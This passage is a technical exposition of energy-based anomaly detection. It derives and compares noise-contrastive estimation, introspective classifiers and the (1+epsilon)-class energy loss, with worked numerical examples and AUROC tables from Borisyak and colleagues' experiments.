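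Dai and Du derive this kind of training from a lower bound. For any density q on Ω,

log Z ≥ (mean of g(x) over samples from q) + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. The two sides are equal only when q = P_g. Training the generator raises the right-hand side, which moves its samples towards high logits while the entropy keeps them from collapsing onto one point. Training the classifier then lowers the logit on those samples.

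In the example with the narrow peak, the true log Z is 3.20. A generator that reproduces the broad normal distribution but misses the peak gives a bound of 0.92. One that produces only points in the peak gives 3.09, which is close to the true value even though the generator misses the rest of the distribution. Generators typically fail in this way, covering some high-probability regions and missing others. A generator can find a narrow peak that uniform noise would miss, but only if its training leads it there.

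Sampling from the generator takes little computation, but the generator is a second network to train, and the entropy of a flexible generator is hard to calculate. Training the classifier should also lower log Z, but a generator that lags behind the classifier gives only a lower bound on log Z. Training can then reduce the bound while log Z stays high.

### Log Z as a learned parameter

Noise-contrastive estimation, introduced by Gutmann and Hyvärinen in 2010, needs no samples from the model. It replaces log Z with a free number c and writes the log-density as g(x) − c. Maximum likelihood would drive c towards minus infinity, because that makes every training input seem more probable. Noise-contrastive estimation prevents this by training a classifier to tell data from noise with a known density q(x). With equal numbers of each, the classifier's logit is

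h(x) = g(x) − c − log q(x)

The classifier labels noise as data if c is too small and data as noise if c is too large. With enough data and a network that can represent the true density, the best c equals log Z.

When the noise is uniform on Ω, −log q(x) equals log |Ω|, and the method is the same as the classification against a uniform background described earlier. The network's last bias absorbs c. In the normal example c is 0.92, so the logit at x = 0 is −0.92 + 3.00 = 2.08, as before. At the optimum, the integral of exp(h) over Ω is |Ω|, so the classifier has learned its own normalising constant.

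The method needs only one pass per noise point, but its accuracy depends heavily on the noise. Dai and Du advise using noise that covers the data and resembles it, since a classifier that easily separates the two learns little about the data. Uniform noise covers the data but, in many dimensions, resembles it very poorly.

A variant called ranking noise-contrastive estimation trains the network to pick out one familiar input from among K noise points. The constant c cancels because it appears in every candidate's score. Dai and Du show that the gradient is the maximum-likelihood gradient with an importance-sampling estimate in place of the model's samples. With uniform noise, this is the estimator from the worked example, except that the weighted sum also includes the familiar input. If that input has by far the highest logit, it receives nearly all the weight, so the upward and downward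 pushes on its logit almost cancel and training stalls, as it does in classification against distant uniform points.

Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, looks at the estimate of Z when the network is fixed. For equal numbers of data and noise points, the best c satisfies

sum of f(x) over noise points = sum of (1 − f(x)) over familiar inputs

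where f is the sigmoid of h. This is the balance between downward and upward pushes from the previous section. Martino sets out the algebra by which it coincides with optimal bridge sampling, a statistical method that estimates a normalising constant from samples of two distributions.

The equivalence helps explain why the classifier's estimate is more stable than one from noise points alone. In importance sampling, a single noise point that happens to land in the narrow peak multiplies the estimate by about 180. In the balance equation, the same point can add at most 1 to a sum of about 190, so the estimate barely changes. Reverse importance sampling, which uses familiar inputs alone, also works poorly. It estimates Z as |Ω| divided by the mean of exp(−g(x)) over those inputs, and Martino shows that it overestimates Z on average. With 1,000 familiar inputs from the normal example, the estimate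 would typically be nearly three times too high, because hardly any inputs fall in the tails that dominate the mean.

A stable estimate can still be wrong. The result assumes that the familiar inputs come from P_g, which is false while the model has a high peak where there is no data. In the example, the balance equation would still give a Z near 2.5 instead of 24.5. Only negative samples that reach the peak can reveal it.

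### Retraining a classifier against its own samples

Another line of work keeps the classification loss but draws the negative samples from the classifier. Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, use the identity from the previous section, which follows from Bayes' rule. With p₋(x) as the density of the negatives, it reads

p(x) = exp(g(x)) p₋(x)

The procedure draws new samples from the right-hand side, labels them as negatives and retrains the classifier. As training proceeds, these "pseudo-negatives" come closer to the data and the decision boundary tightens around it.

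Tu proposed the idea in 2007, using hand-designed features and a sequence of boosted classifiers, which combine many weak decision rules. Jin and colleagues describe his version as relying on slow sampling methods such as Gibbs sampling, which updates one variable at a time. Their version uses a single convolutional network. Sampling starts from Gaussian noise and raises the logit by gradient steps on the input, optionally with Langevin noise. They tried stopping as soon as a sample crossed the decision boundary, stopping at high confidence, and running a large fixed number of steps. The choice made no major difference to classification accuracy.

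Jin and colleagues wanted better supervised classifiers, and they report improvements on handwritten digits, small photographs and house numbers. Their formula for new samples always multiplies exp(g(x)) by the original Gaussian density. After the first round, however, the classifier has also trained against other negatives, so the formula no longer follows exactly from Bayes' rule, which matters if the logit is to serve as a novelty score. *Introspective Generative Modeling* (2017) avoids this by multiplying each round's exp(g(x)) by the previous round's density. The log-density is then the sum of the logits from all rounds plus the log-density of the initial noise. According to *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017), this version typically needs a sequence of 10 to 60 networks to generate good images.

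The logit also loses information as the pseudo-negatives improve. Once they match the data exactly, the best classifier against them gives every input a logit of 0. Jin and colleagues keep the negatives from earlier rounds in the training set, so training still pushes the logit down to some extent on inputs far from the data. But if half of all negatives follow p, the ideal logit can never exceed log 2 (0.69), and differences among familiar inputs shrink. Jin and colleagues recognise that adding more pseudo-negatives can eventually harm classification, and suggest using validation data to decide when to stop. A maximum-likelihood model doesn't have this problem, because its logit still equals the log-density plus a constant at the optimum, where the opposing pushes cancel.

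Borisyak and colleagues interpret the method as importance sampling for the uniform-background loss. Points from P_g can replace uniform ones if each has weight 1/(|Ω| P_g(x)). This puts more samples where the logit is high, but the weights contain Z, so Z still has to be estimated. To limit the computation, one can freeze the sampling distribution, estimate Z once and take several training steps before repeating. The binary loss in Jin and colleagues' method weights every pseudo-negative equally, so its optimum depends on the distribution of the pseudo-negatives as well as on p, and does not necessarily rank inputs by density.

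### Energy as an anomaly score

Zhai and colleagues (2016) applied energy-based models directly to anomaly detection in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*. Their energy function is a fully connected, recurrent or convolutional network, depending on whether the data are plain vectors, sequences or images. They examined two scores for a new input, its energy and its reconstruction error.

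They trained these models by denoising score matching, which avoids computing Z and needs no negative samples. One adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a training input x to obtain x̃, then trains the slope of the logit at x̃ to equal (x − x̃)/σ², which points back to x. Z doesn't affect this slope because it is the same for every input. The method takes little compute because it needs no chains, but it trains the network only on how the logit changes near the data. Dai and Du note that the learned slopes are inaccurate where data are scarce, such as between separate clusters. A region far from the data can also have low energy without affecting the loss, a weakness shared by short chains that start at the data.

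A model trained this way also provides a reconstruction, x + σ² ∇ₓg(x). The reconstruction error grows with the steepness of the logit, so it is a different score from the energy. Midway between the two clusters in the earlier example, the slope is zero by symmetry, so the reconstruction error is zero even though the density is 134,000 times lower than at the cluster centres. The energy would correctly rank this point as novel if the model had learned how much lower the density is there.

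*Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019) compared Zhai and colleagues' approach with an energy function trained against a generator. On the KDD network data, the generator-trained energy scored 0.199 higher than their approach on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and performed about as well as DAGMM, a dedicated anomaly detection method. On handwritten digits, it outperformed variational autoencoders. The gain on the KDD data is only weak evidence that negative samples help to raise the energy away from the data, because the paper compared complete methods rather than varying only the source of negative samples.

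## The (1+ε)-class loss and its energy version, 2019–2020

An energy-based model learns from familiar inputs and its own samples, so it does not use known anomalies, such as attacks a network administrator has already seen. A two-class classifier uses them, but its output is unconstrained in regions where there are no known anomalies. In 2019, Borisyak and colleagues combined the two approaches in a loss they call "one plus epsilon", or OPE, and derived an energy version, EOPE. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the work as *(1 + epsilon)-class Classification* (Borisyak, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2020).

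### Three terms in one loss

The OPE loss is

L(f) = ½ [L⁺ + γ L⁻ + (1 − ε) L⁰]

where

- L⁺ = −(mean of log f(x) over familiar inputs)
- L⁻ = −(mean of log(1 − f(x)) over known anomalies)
- L⁰ = −(mean of log(1 − f(x)) over uniform points in Ω)

The weight γ should ideally be the ratio of anomalies to familiar inputs in the real world, because L⁺ + γL⁻ then matches the ordinary two-class loss. If there is one attack for every ten normal connections, γ is 0.1. The number ε lies between 0 and 1 and controls the uniform term. At ε = 1 the uniform term vanishes, which leaves a two-class classifier. At ε = 0 it has full weight, but the known anomalies still count with weight γ, so the loss is not strictly one-class even though 1+ε equals 1.

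Minimising the loss separately at each x, as for the uniform background, gives

f*(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + γ p₋(x) + (1 − ε)/|Ω|)

The last term in the denominator is a positive constant for any ε below 1, so the expression never becomes 0/0 and equals zero wherever the familiar density is zero.

Without known anomalies, the optimal logit is

g*(x) = log p(x) + log |Ω| − log(1 − ε)

so ε adds the same amount to every logit. Borisyak and colleagues used ε = 0.95 in all their experiments, which adds log 20, or 3.00. For the standard normal data on Ω = [−10, 10], the logits become:

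| x | Logit, ε = 0 | Logit, ε = 0.95 | Output, ε = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 5.07 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 3.07 | 0.956 |
| 3 | −2.42 | 0.57 | 0.639 |
| 5 | −10.4 | −7.43 | 0.0006 |

The ranking is unchanged. The output now crosses 0.5 at x = ±3.19 instead of ±2.04, and only 0.14% of familiar inputs lie beyond those points. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, ε = 0.95 moves the default decision boundary to the density level ρ = 0.05, where familiar inputs are one-twentieth as dense as uniform points. Making Ω twenty times larger would have the same effect on the ideal logit, but it would also spread the uniform points twenty times more thinly.

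### What ε does when there are known anomalies

The choice of ε affects the ranking when the training data include known anomalies. Such examples are most useful where a density threshold fails, as it did for the straw textures that Tax and Duin studied. *NFAD*, a later paper that extends the OPE method, includes them in training on the grounds that some anomalies look so much like normal inputs that only labelled examples can help.

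Suppose known anomalies are spread evenly between x = 2 and x = 4 in the normal example, with γ = 0.1. The input x = 3 lies among them, while at x = −4 there are no known anomalies and familiar inputs are very rare.

| ε | Logit at x = 3 | Logit at x = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.12 | −5.92 |
| 0.95 | −2.47 | −2.93 |
| 0.999 | −2.42 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −2.42 | no upper limit |

At ε = 0 the known anomalies matter little, and the detector ranks −4 as much more novel than 3, mostly because −4 is rarer. At ε = 0.95 it ranks the two inputs as nearly equally novel. At ε = 0.999 the output at −4 is above 0.5, although only about one familiar input in 30,000 lies that far out on the left. At ε = 1 the formula gives an output of 1 everywhere outside the interval from 2 to 4. A real network with no training data near −4 could give any output there.

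Borisyak and colleagues observe that for a flexible network, even ε close to 1 produces a very different solution from two-class training. This is because any positive weight on the uniform term determines the logit where neither group has data. A less flexible network can't adjust its output in one place without changing it elsewhere, so ε also affects its ranking when there are no known anomalies.

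### From uniform points to log Z

The uniform term has the variance problem described earlier because, in many dimensions, almost no uniform points land among the data. Since the penalty only has to lower the output away from the data, Borisyak and colleagues looked for a substitute they could estimate from the model's own samples. Their derivation has four steps.

1. Because 1 − f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(g(x))), the uniform term L⁰ is the mean of log(1 + exp(g(x))) over Ω.
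2. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the mean. So L⁰ ≤ log(1 + mean of exp(g(x)) over Ω).
3. The mean of exp(g(x)) over Ω is Z/|Ω|, so L⁰ ≤ log(1 + Z/|Ω|).
4. If Z is much larger than |Ω|, the 1 makes little difference, and the bound is close to log Z − log |Ω|.

The constant log |Ω| has no effect on training, which leaves log Z as the penalty. The EOPE loss is

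L(g) = ½ [L⁺ + γ L⁻ + (1 − ε) log Z]

The 2019 version contains two slips that can confuse a reader. Borisyak and colleagues define a constant C as the density of the uniform distribution, which is 1/|Ω|, but then write the bound as log(1 + Z/C), which is correct only if C is the volume |Ω|. They also omit a logarithm from the definition of the penalty, which sets log Z equal to the integral of exp(g(x)) rather than to its logarithm. The gradient they give is correct for log Z.

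### A different penalty rather than an approximation

Some simple cases show how close log Z − log |Ω| comes to the uniform term it replaces.

| Value of exp(g) | Uniform term L⁰ | Bound log(1 + Z/\|Ω\|) | log Z − log \|Ω\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 on all of Ω | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| 19 on 1% of Ω, 0 elsewhere | 0.030 | 0.174 | −1.66 |
| 10,000 on 1% of Ω, 0 elsewhere | 0.092 | 4.62 | 4.61 |

The approximation works when the logit is high and nearly constant across Ω, a situation that training is meant to end. When the logit is high on only 1% of Ω, the approximation gives −1.66, but the uniform term can't be negative. In the last row Z is 100 times |Ω|, so the condition in step 4 holds and the approximation is close to the bound. However, the bound is 50 times the uniform term, because Jensen's inequality is very loose when a few points contribute most of the total.

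The two penalties also have different slopes. In the second row, raising the logit by 0.1 on the 1% of Ω adds about 0.001 to the uniform term and 0.1 to log Z. Lowering the logit by 10 reduces the uniform term almost to zero, and lowering it further hardly changes that term. The same drop reduces log Z by 10, and a second drop of 10 would reduce it by another 10. The uniform term therefore stops lowering the logits once outputs are low across most of Ω, whereas log Z keeps lowering them with a gradient of constant total size, concentrated where the logit is highest.

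So log Z is best seen as a new penalty that needs its own justification. One way to justify it is to work out which logit minimises the new loss.

### The exact optimum of the energy loss

Borisyak and colleagues don't solve for the minimiser, but it takes only a short calculation. Without known anomalies, and leaving out the factor ½, the loss is

J(g) = ∫_Ω p(x) log(1 + exp(−g(x))) dx + (1 − ε) log Z

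Its derivative with respect to the logit at a single point x is

−p(x)/(1 + exp(g(x))) + (1 − ε) exp(g(x))/Z

Setting this to zero gives the condition

**p(x) = (1 − ε) exp(g(x)) (1 + exp(g(x))) / Z**

Both parts of J are convex in g, so a logit that satisfies this condition everywhere is a global minimum. The condition is a quadratic equation in exp(g(x)), and its positive solution is

exp(g(x)) = ½ [√(1 + 4 p(x) Z/(1 − ε)) − 1]

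The right-hand side increases strictly with p(x), so the logit ranks inputs by density, as it does with the uniform term, but it varies with density in a different way. Where the density is low, exp(g) is far below 1, so the factor 1 + exp(g) is close to 1 and g is close to log p plus a constant. Where the density is high, exp(g) is far above 1, so the right-hand side grows as the square of exp(g) and g grows only half as fast as log p.

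In the normal example with ε = 0.95, solving for Z numerically gives about 92. The resulting logits are:

| x | log p(x) | OPE logit | EOPE logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | 5.07 | 3.28 |
| 2 | −2.92 | 3.07 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −5.42 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 5 | −13.42 | −7.43 | −5.91 |
| 6 | −18.92 | −12.93 | −11.40 |

From x = 0 to x = 2, the log-density falls by 2.00 but the EOPE logit falls by only 1.03. From x = 5 to x = 6, both fall by 5.50. This explains a remark by Borisyak and colleagues, who plotted both losses on a two-dimensional toy dataset for several values of ε. The solutions looked similar for every ε below 1, but the energy version seemed to penalise large predictions too heavily. The loss itself compresses the logits at high density, so better sampling would not remove the effect. The compression brings the logits of common and less common familiar inputs closer together but leaves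 the ideal ranking unchanged.

Integrating the condition over Ω gives 1 = (1 − ε)(1 + mean of exp(g) under P_g), and therefore

mean of exp(g) under P_g = ε/(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.95 this mean is 19. For data spread evenly over part of Ω, exp(g) is exactly 19 on the data and 0 elsewhere. The second row of the earlier table is therefore the ideal solution for familiar inputs that fill 1% of Ω, and the approximation behind the loss fails badly in that case. In general, the mean of exp(g) under the uniform distribution can't exceed its mean under P_g, which gives more weight to points with high logits. So at the optimum Z is at most 19 times |Ω|, and it is far below |Ω| when the data fill only a tiny part of the region.

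With ε = 0 the mean would have to be zero, which is impossible because exp(g) is always positive, so the loss has no finite minimiser. Lowering the bias always reduces the loss, which approaches the maximum-likelihood loss of an energy-based model as the bias falls without limit.

For small positive ε, almost all logits are negative and g follows log p nearly everywhere. For ε close to 1, more of the data lie in the range where g follows half of log p. Changing ε only shifts the logit in the uniform version, but also changes its shape in the energy version.

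### Why moderate logits help in many dimensions

The condition does not depend on the size |Ω|. As long as Ω contains the support, enlarging it leaves the ideal EOPE logit unchanged but raises every OPE logit. This helps with the stalling described earlier. If the familiar data fill a cube half as wide as Ω in 28 dimensions, the ideal OPE logit on the data is 19.4 with ε = 0 and 22.4 with ε = 0.95, and at such values the loss on familiar inputs has almost no slope. The ideal EOPE logit is log 19, or 2.94, in any number of dimensions.

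If a small region of the cube is ten times less dense than the rest, its ideal EOPE logit is 1.74. The loss on a familiar input is 0.16 there and 0.05 in the rest of the cube. Training can respond to this difference of 0.11, whereas the differences in the uniform version with ε = 0 are about 4 × 10⁻⁸. In principle, the energy version therefore solves two problems, because it draws negative samples where the logit is high and the loss on familiar inputs still pushes the logit up.

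The average output on familiar inputs can show that training has not settled. Adding a small constant to every logit raises log Z by that constant and lowers the loss on familiar inputs by the constant times the mean of 1 − f(x). At the optimum the two effects cancel, so this mean is 1 − ε and the average output is ε. This holds for any network whose final layer has a trainable bias. In a run with ε = 0.95, an average far from 0.95 therefore means that training has not settled. An average close to 0.95 doesn't prove that the negative samples are good, because every negative sample has the same effect on the bias wherever it lies.

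### Known anomalies in the energy version

With known anomalies, the same calculation gives

p₊(x) = γ p₋(x) exp(g(x)) + (1 − ε) exp(g(x)) (1 + exp(g(x))) / Z

Where known anomalies dominate, exp(g) is close to p₊/(γp₋), as it would be for an ordinary two-class classifier. The equation reduces to the earlier condition where there are no known anomalies.

When the dimension is high, known anomalies have less influence in the energy version than in the uniform version. If γp₋ is a tenth of the familiar density in one small part of the 28-dimensional cube, with ε = 0.95, the ideal OPE logit there falls from 22.4 to 2.3, because the uniform background density is so low that even a few known anomalies exceed it. The ideal EOPE logit falls only from 2.94 to 2.09. Its effective background density is (1 − ε)(1 + exp(g))/Z, which on the data is one-nineteenth of the familiar density in any number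 of dimensions. Someone who trusts the labelled anomalies can raise γ to compensate.

### The ordering theorem

Borisyak and colleagues justify the energy loss with a theorem about the ranking. They assume that the familiar density p is continuous and that its support is open and equal to Ω. According to their Theorem 1, any continuous function g that minimises the loss without known anomalies is a strictly increasing function of p. If p comes arbitrarily close to zero within Ω, g also tends to minus infinity as p tends to zero.

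The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that x₁ is rarer than x₂, but its logit is at least as high.
2. Lower the logit slightly in a small ball around x₁ and raise it in an equally small ball around x₂, choosing the amounts so that Z stays the same.
3. Since exp(g) is at least as large around x₁, a given cut there frees enough of Z to pay for a rise of about the same size or more around x₂.
4. Familiar inputs are more common around x₂, and their loss is at least as sensitive to the logit there. The loss on familiar inputs therefore falls while the penalty stays constant, so the original g was not a minimiser.

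The statement about minus infinity follows from a similar exchange between a region of very low density and a denser one. If g had a finite lower limit, lowering g further where p is tiny and raising it elsewhere could still reduce the loss.

The argument starts from two points with different densities, so it doesn't cover the case where p is constant over Ω. The explicit formula covers this case because equal densities always give equal logits. It also gives the exact increasing function, while the theorem proves only that one exists.

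A greater limitation for novelty detection is the assumption that Ω equals the support. This excludes every input with p(x) = 0, such as an attack unlike anything in normal traffic, and a useful Ω must contain such inputs. Where p(x) = 0, the loss on familiar inputs does not depend on g(x), but lowering g(x) still reduces log Z slightly. The logit therefore falls without limit there, which is the right behaviour for a detector. However, no finite function then minimises the loss on the larger region, so the theorem, which assumes that a minimiser exists, no longer applies, and training can approach the ideal solution but not reach it.

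### The training loop

Each pass through the EOPE algorithm does the following:

1. Draw m familiar inputs from the training data.
2. Draw m known anomalies, if there are any.
3. Run MCMC to obtain m negative samples from the density proportional to exp(g(x)).
4. Compute the gradient of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) over the familiar inputs, which raises their logits.
5. Compute the gradient of log(1 + exp(g(x))) over the known anomalies, which lowers theirs.
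6. Compute the gradient of g(x) over the negative samples, which also lowers their logits.
7. Add the three gradients with weights 1, γ and 1 − ε, and use the total to update the network's weights with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

The loop repeats until training converges. Each negative sample pushes the logit down with strength 1 − ε, or 0.05, whatever its value, while each familiar input pushes it up with strength 1 − f(x). If all the familiar inputs have an output of 0.9, the total upward push is twice the downward one, and the average logit rises.

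The uniform version, which Borisyak and colleagues call brute-force OPE, replaces step 3 with uniform noise, and each noise point pushes down with strength (1 − ε) f(x). Their 2019 listing for this version mistakenly computes the gradient for known anomalies at the uniform points instead of at the anomalies.

The chains in step 3 are persistent and move four steps per weight update, so each takes 40,000 steps over 10,000 updates. Each update discards the previous negative samples as training data, whereas Jin and colleagues keep all of theirs. Discarding old samples lets the penalty follow the current logit, but the chains must return to an old peak if it reappears.

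Borisyak and colleagues tried three sources of negative samples for the energy loss: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faster sampler of their own, and a generator network like the one proposed by Kim and Bengio. They used convolutional networks for images and five-layer dense networks for tabular data, with a learning rate of 0.0005.

### A faster sampler with the wrong distribution

Their own sampler borrows its rule from RMSProp, an optimisation algorithm that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. For each coordinate of a sample x, it computes

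m_{t+1} = ρ m_t + (1 − ρ) (∇ₓg)²

x_{t+1} = x_t + η [∇ₓg / √m_{t+1} + λ ξ_t]

Here m is the running average of the squared slope, ρ controls how slowly it changes, η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ sets the amount of noise. Borisyak and colleagues describe this as a highly degenerate form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

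Dividing by √m makes a chain's speed almost independent of the logit's steepness. If the slope is constant, the ratio ∇ₓg/√m settles at 1 or −1, so each coordinate moves by about η per step whether the slope is 0.01 or 100. With η = 0.1, a chain covers a distance of 10 in about 100 steps. An ordinary Langevin chain with the same η would drift by only 0.001 per step at the lower slope and jump by 10 at the higher one, which could take it across the peak. The running average lags behind changes in slope, so if a chain moves suddenly from a flat region to a steep one, its first step there can be up to 1/√(1 − ρ) times the usual size, or about 3.2 times for ρ = 0.9.

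The EOPE sampler applies RMSProp scaling only to the drift, so its positions do not follow P_g. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) uses the same scaling to sample network weights, but it also scales the noise to match and adds a correction term because the scaling varies with position. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) states the general result that Langevin diffusion keeps its target distribution under such scaling when the drift, the noise and the correction change together.

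The size of the error is easy to calculate for a Gaussian peak with standard deviation σ. The slope at distance x from the centre is −x/σ². If the running average changes slowly and the samples have standard deviation s, then √m is about s/σ², so the ratio is −x/s and σ cancels. Each step is therefore

x_{t+1} = x_t − η x_t/s + ηλ ξ_t

The spread stays constant only if s equals η(1 + λ²)/2. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, whether the true standard deviation is 1 or 100. The negative samples therefore gather near the top of a broad peak, and few fall on its sides. A larger λ spreads them more widely, but one λ can't suit peaks of different widths.

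The exact solution instead requires negative samples that are more spread out than the familiar data, because P_g(x) equals p(x)(1 − f(x))/(1 − ε) at the optimum. In the normal example with ε = 0.95, they should be 0.72 times as dense as familiar inputs at x = 0 and 5.9 times as dense at x = 3. About 86% of them should lie within 2 of the centre, compared with 95% of familiar inputs.

Borisyak and colleagues argue that approximate sampling is acceptable because, for ε close to 1, the penalty matters only where familiar inputs are rare. The calculation above supports this only in part. The penalty is relatively stronger in sparse regions, but most of its samples should still land among the data, where they determine how the logit varies with density. A sampler that favours the tops of peaks will flatten them and can distort the ranking of familiar inputs. Such a sampler is better suited to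 finding an unwanted peak away from the data, because it climbs quickly and every update lowers the logit where it arrives. This may be more useful for novelty detection, but Theorem 1 assumes the exact log Z and gives no guarantee for a network trained this way.

### Steep logits and the edge of Ω

Borisyak and colleagues found that training with the energy loss soon produced very steep logits, which interfered badly with the sampling. On steep slopes, ordinary Langevin steps overshoot, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs very small steps to avoid rejecting its proposals. One reason for the steepness is that the exact solution for the logit is finite on the data and minus infinity where p is zero, so continued training keeps deepening the drop at the edge of the support. A finite training set makes this worse because its inputs are isolated points, and the loss alone would favour a separate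 spike at each one. Only the network's smoothness or early stopping prevents these spikes.

Their remedy, which follows a 2009 paper by Tieleman and Hinton on persistent chains, adds a small penalty on the squared logits of the negative samples:

log Z + c × (mean of g(x)² over samples from P_g), with c = 0.001

(The 2019 paper omits the logarithm from log Z here too.) If the sample positions are treated as fixed, the extra term multiplies the downward push on each negative sample's logit by 1 + 2cg(x). This factor is 1.006 at a logit of 3, 0.5 at −250 and zero at −500, where the logit stops falling. The term prevents extreme drops but still allows slopes steep enough to disrupt a chain. It also acts only at the negative samples, so it doesn't directly limit the logit in regions that the chains don't reach.

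The sampler's two equations do not keep chains inside Ω, so an implementation has to add a rule that does. Without one, chains can follow a rising logit out of Ω, and the updates then no longer estimate the gradient of log Z over Ω.

Even with perfect sampling, neither OPE nor EOPE constrains the logit of an input outside Ω unless that input is in the training data. The safest rule is to flag every input outside Ω as novel without running the network, as El-Yaniv and Nisenson do for inputs in the empty cells of their grid.

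## What the experiments showed, and rival penalties, 2019–2021

Borisyak and colleagues tested both losses on six datasets. HIGGS and SUSY contain simulated particle collisions, which physicists use to train classifiers that pick out rare new particles. KDD-99 contains the network traffic described in the first section. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small photographs and Omniglot of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The researchers used each MNIST and CIFAR-10 class in turn as the familiar class, and did the same with Omniglot's Greek, Braille and Futurama alphabets.

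Borisyak and colleagues compared their method with a robust autoencoder, Deep SVDD, an ordinary two-class network, and a classifier trained on an autoencoder's compressed features. They kept the networks as similar as possible, set ε to 0.95 throughout and left the test sets unchanged. They varied the number of known anomalies in training from one task to the next.

### Results without known anomalies

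The average AUROCs in the one-class case were:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Omniglot | KDD-99 | HIGGS | SUSY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust autoencoder | 0.978 | 0.585 | 0.771 | 0.972 | 0.530 | 0.394 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.641 | 0.546 | 0.640 | 0.939 | 0.497 | 0.541 |
| OPE, uniform noise | 0.786 | 0.549 | 0.591 | 0.398 | 0.499 | 0.648 |
| EOPE, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.694 | 0.547 | 0.710 | 0.786 | 0.491 | 0.472 |
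| EOPE, RMSProp sampler | 0.720 | 0.565 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.498 | 0.443 |
| EOPE, generator | 0.793 | 0.564 | 0.696 | 0.602 | 0.531 | 0.468 |

The robust autoencoder beat every version of the energy loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Omniglot and KDD-99, by a wide margin on MNIST and KDD-99. Its score is the error in rebuilding an input, so a natural response is to use that error as the energy, as normalised autoencoders later did.

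The theory predicts that log Z helps most where uniform points miss the data. On KDD-99 and Omniglot, all three energy versions did beat uniform noise. On MNIST only the generator version beat it, by 0.007, and on SUSY uniform noise performed far better.

No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.531 on HIGGS, although a two-class network trained with a million labelled anomalies reached 0.858. The features therefore distinguish the two kinds of collision, but the anomalies apparently don't lie mainly where familiar collisions are rare. On SUSY, the energy versions scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank the anomalies as more familiar than the familiar events. A density rule gives this result when anomalies gather where familiar inputs are common, as in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's example of an intruder who imitates legitimate users. Poor sampling could also produce it, and the AUROC alone doesn't show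 which is the cause.

### What a few known anomalies add

The results change when training includes some anomalies. One known class of anomaly supplies only ten training images on the image datasets, and up to 1,000 records of one type of attack on KDD-99.

| Known anomalies | Two-class network | Autoencoder features + classifier | OPE, uniform | EOPE, Hamiltonian | EOPE, RMSProp | EOPE, generator |
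|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-99, 1 class | 0.571 | 0.315 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.824 | 0.767 |
| KDD-99, 8 classes | 0.619 | 0.865 | 0.541 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.786 |
| HIGGS, 10,000 events | 0.566 | 0.603 | 0.572 | 0.648 | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| SUSY, 100 events | 0.658 | 0.715 | 0.678 | 0.738 | 0.714 | 0.670 |
| SUSY, 10,000 events | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| MNIST, 1 class | 0.879 | 0.934 | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
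| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 0.659 | 0.587 | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 classes | 0.748 | 0.671 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.719 |
| Omniglot, 1 class | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.801 | 0.821 | 0.808 |

With one known class of attack on KDD-99, the energy loss with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.885, compared with 0.571 for the two-class network. The method was designed to fix this weakness in the two-class network, and it fixes much of it. But the robust autoencoder scored 0.972 without training on any attacks, and no version of OPE or EOPE matched that, even with eight known classes.

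HIGGS makes a better case for the energy loss. With 10,000 known anomalies, the Hamiltonian version scored 0.648, above the two-class network (0.566), the classifier on autoencoder features (0.603) and the robust autoencoder (0.530). With a million known anomalies the advantage disappeared, and the two-class network and every version of the new losses scored between 0.848 and 0.861. (The appendix gives the largest sample as 100,000, so one of the two figures is a misprint.)

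The benefit seems greatest when the anomalies overlap with the familiar data and there are enough labels to indicate where, but too few to train a classifier on their own. Even then, the classifier on autoencoder features beat all the new methods on SUSY with 10,000 known anomalies. On CIFAR-10 with four known classes, all three energy versions scored slightly below the two-class network.

On HIGGS with 10,000 known anomalies, the Hamiltonian sampler scored 0.648, while the less accurate RMSProp sampler, which concentrates its samples at the tops of peaks, scored 0.593. On images, the RMSProp sampler did at least as well as the Hamiltonian sampler in every task except one-class Omniglot, so accurate sampling may matter more when the ranking depends on fine differences in density.

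### Why uniform noise seemed to work on images

Borisyak and colleagues were surprised that uniform noise did fairly well on images, and suggested that its gradients might have a low enough variance for training to converge. But low variance isn't necessarily a good sign. Once the network rejects all the noise, the variance is low only because the noise hardly changes the logit in any batch, and the network no longer learns from it.

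The MNIST results fit this reading. With four known digits, the two-class network scored 0.987 and the uniform version 0.986, so the noise added nothing measurable. In the one-class case, the noise provides examples to reject, and a convolutional network that learns to tell pen strokes from noise may also rank some digits usefully. That ability would come from the architecture rather than the noise.

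The main drawback Borisyak and colleagues named was slow training. Sampling adds network passes to every update. By a rough count, an update with uniform noise and no known anomalies processes two batches without sampling, one of familiar inputs and one of noise. Four steps of the RMSProp sampler add four more batches, which triples the work. Four Hamiltonian steps would bring the total to 42 batches, or 21 times the work, if each took ten gradient evaluations.

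### Large spreads and reversed scores

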